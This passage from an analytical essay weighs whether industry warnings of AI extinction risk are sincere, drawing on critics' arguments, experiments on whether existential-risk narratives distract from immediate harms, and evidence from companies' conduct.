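In May 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. On the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accused industry leaders of wanting both to profit from a dangerous technology and to be trusted to control it. They argued that the leaders' proposed rules would cement their own power, and that if the signatories believed present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that another critic, Bryson, called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

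The leaders could have sincerely believed that AI is dangerous and still kept building it if they also believed that a less careful rival would build it anyway. That second belief is convenient for anyone who makes money from building AI.

People who play down the risk can also have a business interest. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculation about its future. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the comparison with Pascal's wager, is a vice president at Google. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so readers can also find an interest among those who take the risk seriously.

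Business interest explains the belief's spread better than its origin, because some LessWrong members feared AI years before companies could use claims about its power to sell chatbots. Companies may since have amplified the message, which would make their statements poor evidence but would not affect the merit of the earlier arguments.

#### The claim that it distracts from present harms

A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Richards and colleagues grant that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere. But they worry that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year, and that a danger so terrible in theory will crowd out laws on other harms.

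*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries try to prevent future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now. The paper also reports that the House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and warned that they should not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

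Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea with three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

The researchers assigned people to read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

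The table shows the estimated effect of reading about existential risk. The P-values are adjusted for multiple comparisons because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and would expect three or four to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
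| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risk seem more plausible but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they increased that concern. In the second, it dropped by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment didn't reproduce the drop, and judging by its unadjusted P-value of 0.45, a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

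*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes the experiments to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because participants can rate every danger highly, while parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after participants saw five headlines, while critics worry about how years of coverage affect officials, funders and journalists. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

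Some evidence from politics is consistent with the experiments. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and similar harms but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite an analysis that found steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations working on it. None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

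#### What the companies do

Companies' conduct is better evidence of their sincerity than their statements, especially when it costs them money. If they talk about extinction only to look powerful or avoid rules, they should welcome attention to distant dangers but resist anything that delays their products or lets outsiders inspect them. Critics gained some support for this view in 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees warning the authorities about safety risks. But such agreements would also count against the idea that companies want everyone to hear how dangerous their technology is.

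Executives from leading AI companies were among the signatories of the July 2026 letter on pacing the frontier. Their signatures are hard to explain as advertising, because a slowdown would cost these companies sales. But they are also weak evidence of sincerity, because signing a letter requires little sacrifice and a slowdown across the whole industry could protect the companies that are already ahead. Jacob Coxon made a larger sacrifice by resigning from Anthropic that September, though his resignation shows only what one employee believed.

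A company could better show that it means what it says by supporting binding rules that hurt it at least as much as its smaller rivals, or by withholding a finished model it could sell. Even then its motives might be mixed, because a company that withholds a model after an accident may fear lawsuits as well as the model.
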